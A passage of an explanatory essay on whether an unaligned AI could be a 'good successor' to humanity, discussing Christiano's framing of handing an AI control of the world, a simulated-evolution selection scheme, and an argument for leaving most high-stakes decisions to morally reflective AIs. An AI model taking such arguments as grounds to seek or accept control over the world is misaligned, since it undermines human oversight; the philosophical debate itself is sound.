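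This doesn't seem to be a special defect of judgements about evolution. Anyone who calls something good applies some standard, and someone who refused to apply any couldn't call evolved values bad either. Debunkers similarly rely on principles about when a belief is justified, and evolution shaped our ability to reason as well. Debunking arguments therefore seem to undermine too much, and some philosophers reject them for this reason. Yudkowsky's advice to examine our minds as well as we can, using the minds we have, applies here too.

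It is a mistake to treat the agreement of selected values with our own as independent confirmation. Suppose a designer reruns evolution until it produces compassionate creatures, then announces that evolution tends towards compassion. The designer has shown only that evolution can produce compassion, because they discarded every run that didn't.

Judging by our own standards also doesn't commit us to wanting copies of ourselves. Parents can be glad that their children live in ways they would never have chosen. A person could likewise judge by their own standards that a machine with very different interests would make good use of the world.

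### What would make a good successor

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 which machines would fit that description. Christiano calls an AI *unaligned* if it isn't trying to do what people want. It is a *good successor* if we should prefer giving it control of the world to taking a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of human extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it, but thought the true share could be anywhere from nothing to more than 90%.

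*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* (2023) explains that Christiano separates the question of whether evolved values would be good from the question of whether an AI deserves moral concern. A machine that can suffer may deserve kindness and still use its power for something worthless. Christiano thinks comparing AIs to companies is just as accurate as the popular comparison to children. An automated soft-drink company that spread across the galaxy in pursuit of profit wouldn't obviously be worth having.

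Christiano describes a plan, which he calls implausible, to argue that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. We simulate the Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. We then test whether its members are "nice", meaning roughly that they would hand their own world to a civilization like themselves rather than risk extinction. If they pass, we give them control of our world. Christiano appeals to the golden rule, saying that if we were in the simulation, we would want the people outside to do this for us.

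This proposal lets evolution run and then keeps only the civilizations that pass a test, which is openly a value judgement. If one civilization in ten passes, the test supplies about 3.3 bits of selection. It leaves their art, family life and nearly everything else to evolution, so it demands much less than a test for human values would. Yet *Philosophical Cyborg* objects that the argument relies heavily on the word "nice" without defining it precisely. Human ideas of niceness also reflect our short lives and great need for each other's help, and other minds may not share them. Bostrom's worry about suffering applies here on an enormous scale, since at that pass rate the simulators would run, on average, nine other histories full of living creatures for every civilization that passed.

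However, a successor needn't come from simulated evolution. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the common assumption that unaligned machines would have alien or random preferences. Heylighen's account supports this objection for language models, which absorb human values from human text. If so, a model whose training went somewhat wrong may be a better successor than anything evolved from scratch.

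Another suggestion is to care less about a machine's first values and more about how it revises them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their priorities in response to moral arguments, once they are aligned and well tested. Evolved values could also improve this way if reflection leads different minds to similar conclusions. A moral realist may hope that it does, but a constructivist has less reason to, because a machine that starts from 100 could reflect perfectly well and never agree with one that started from 011.

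Christiano treats good successors as a fallback. He would prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, because an aligned AI would give people more time to think about what they want before doing anything irreversible.
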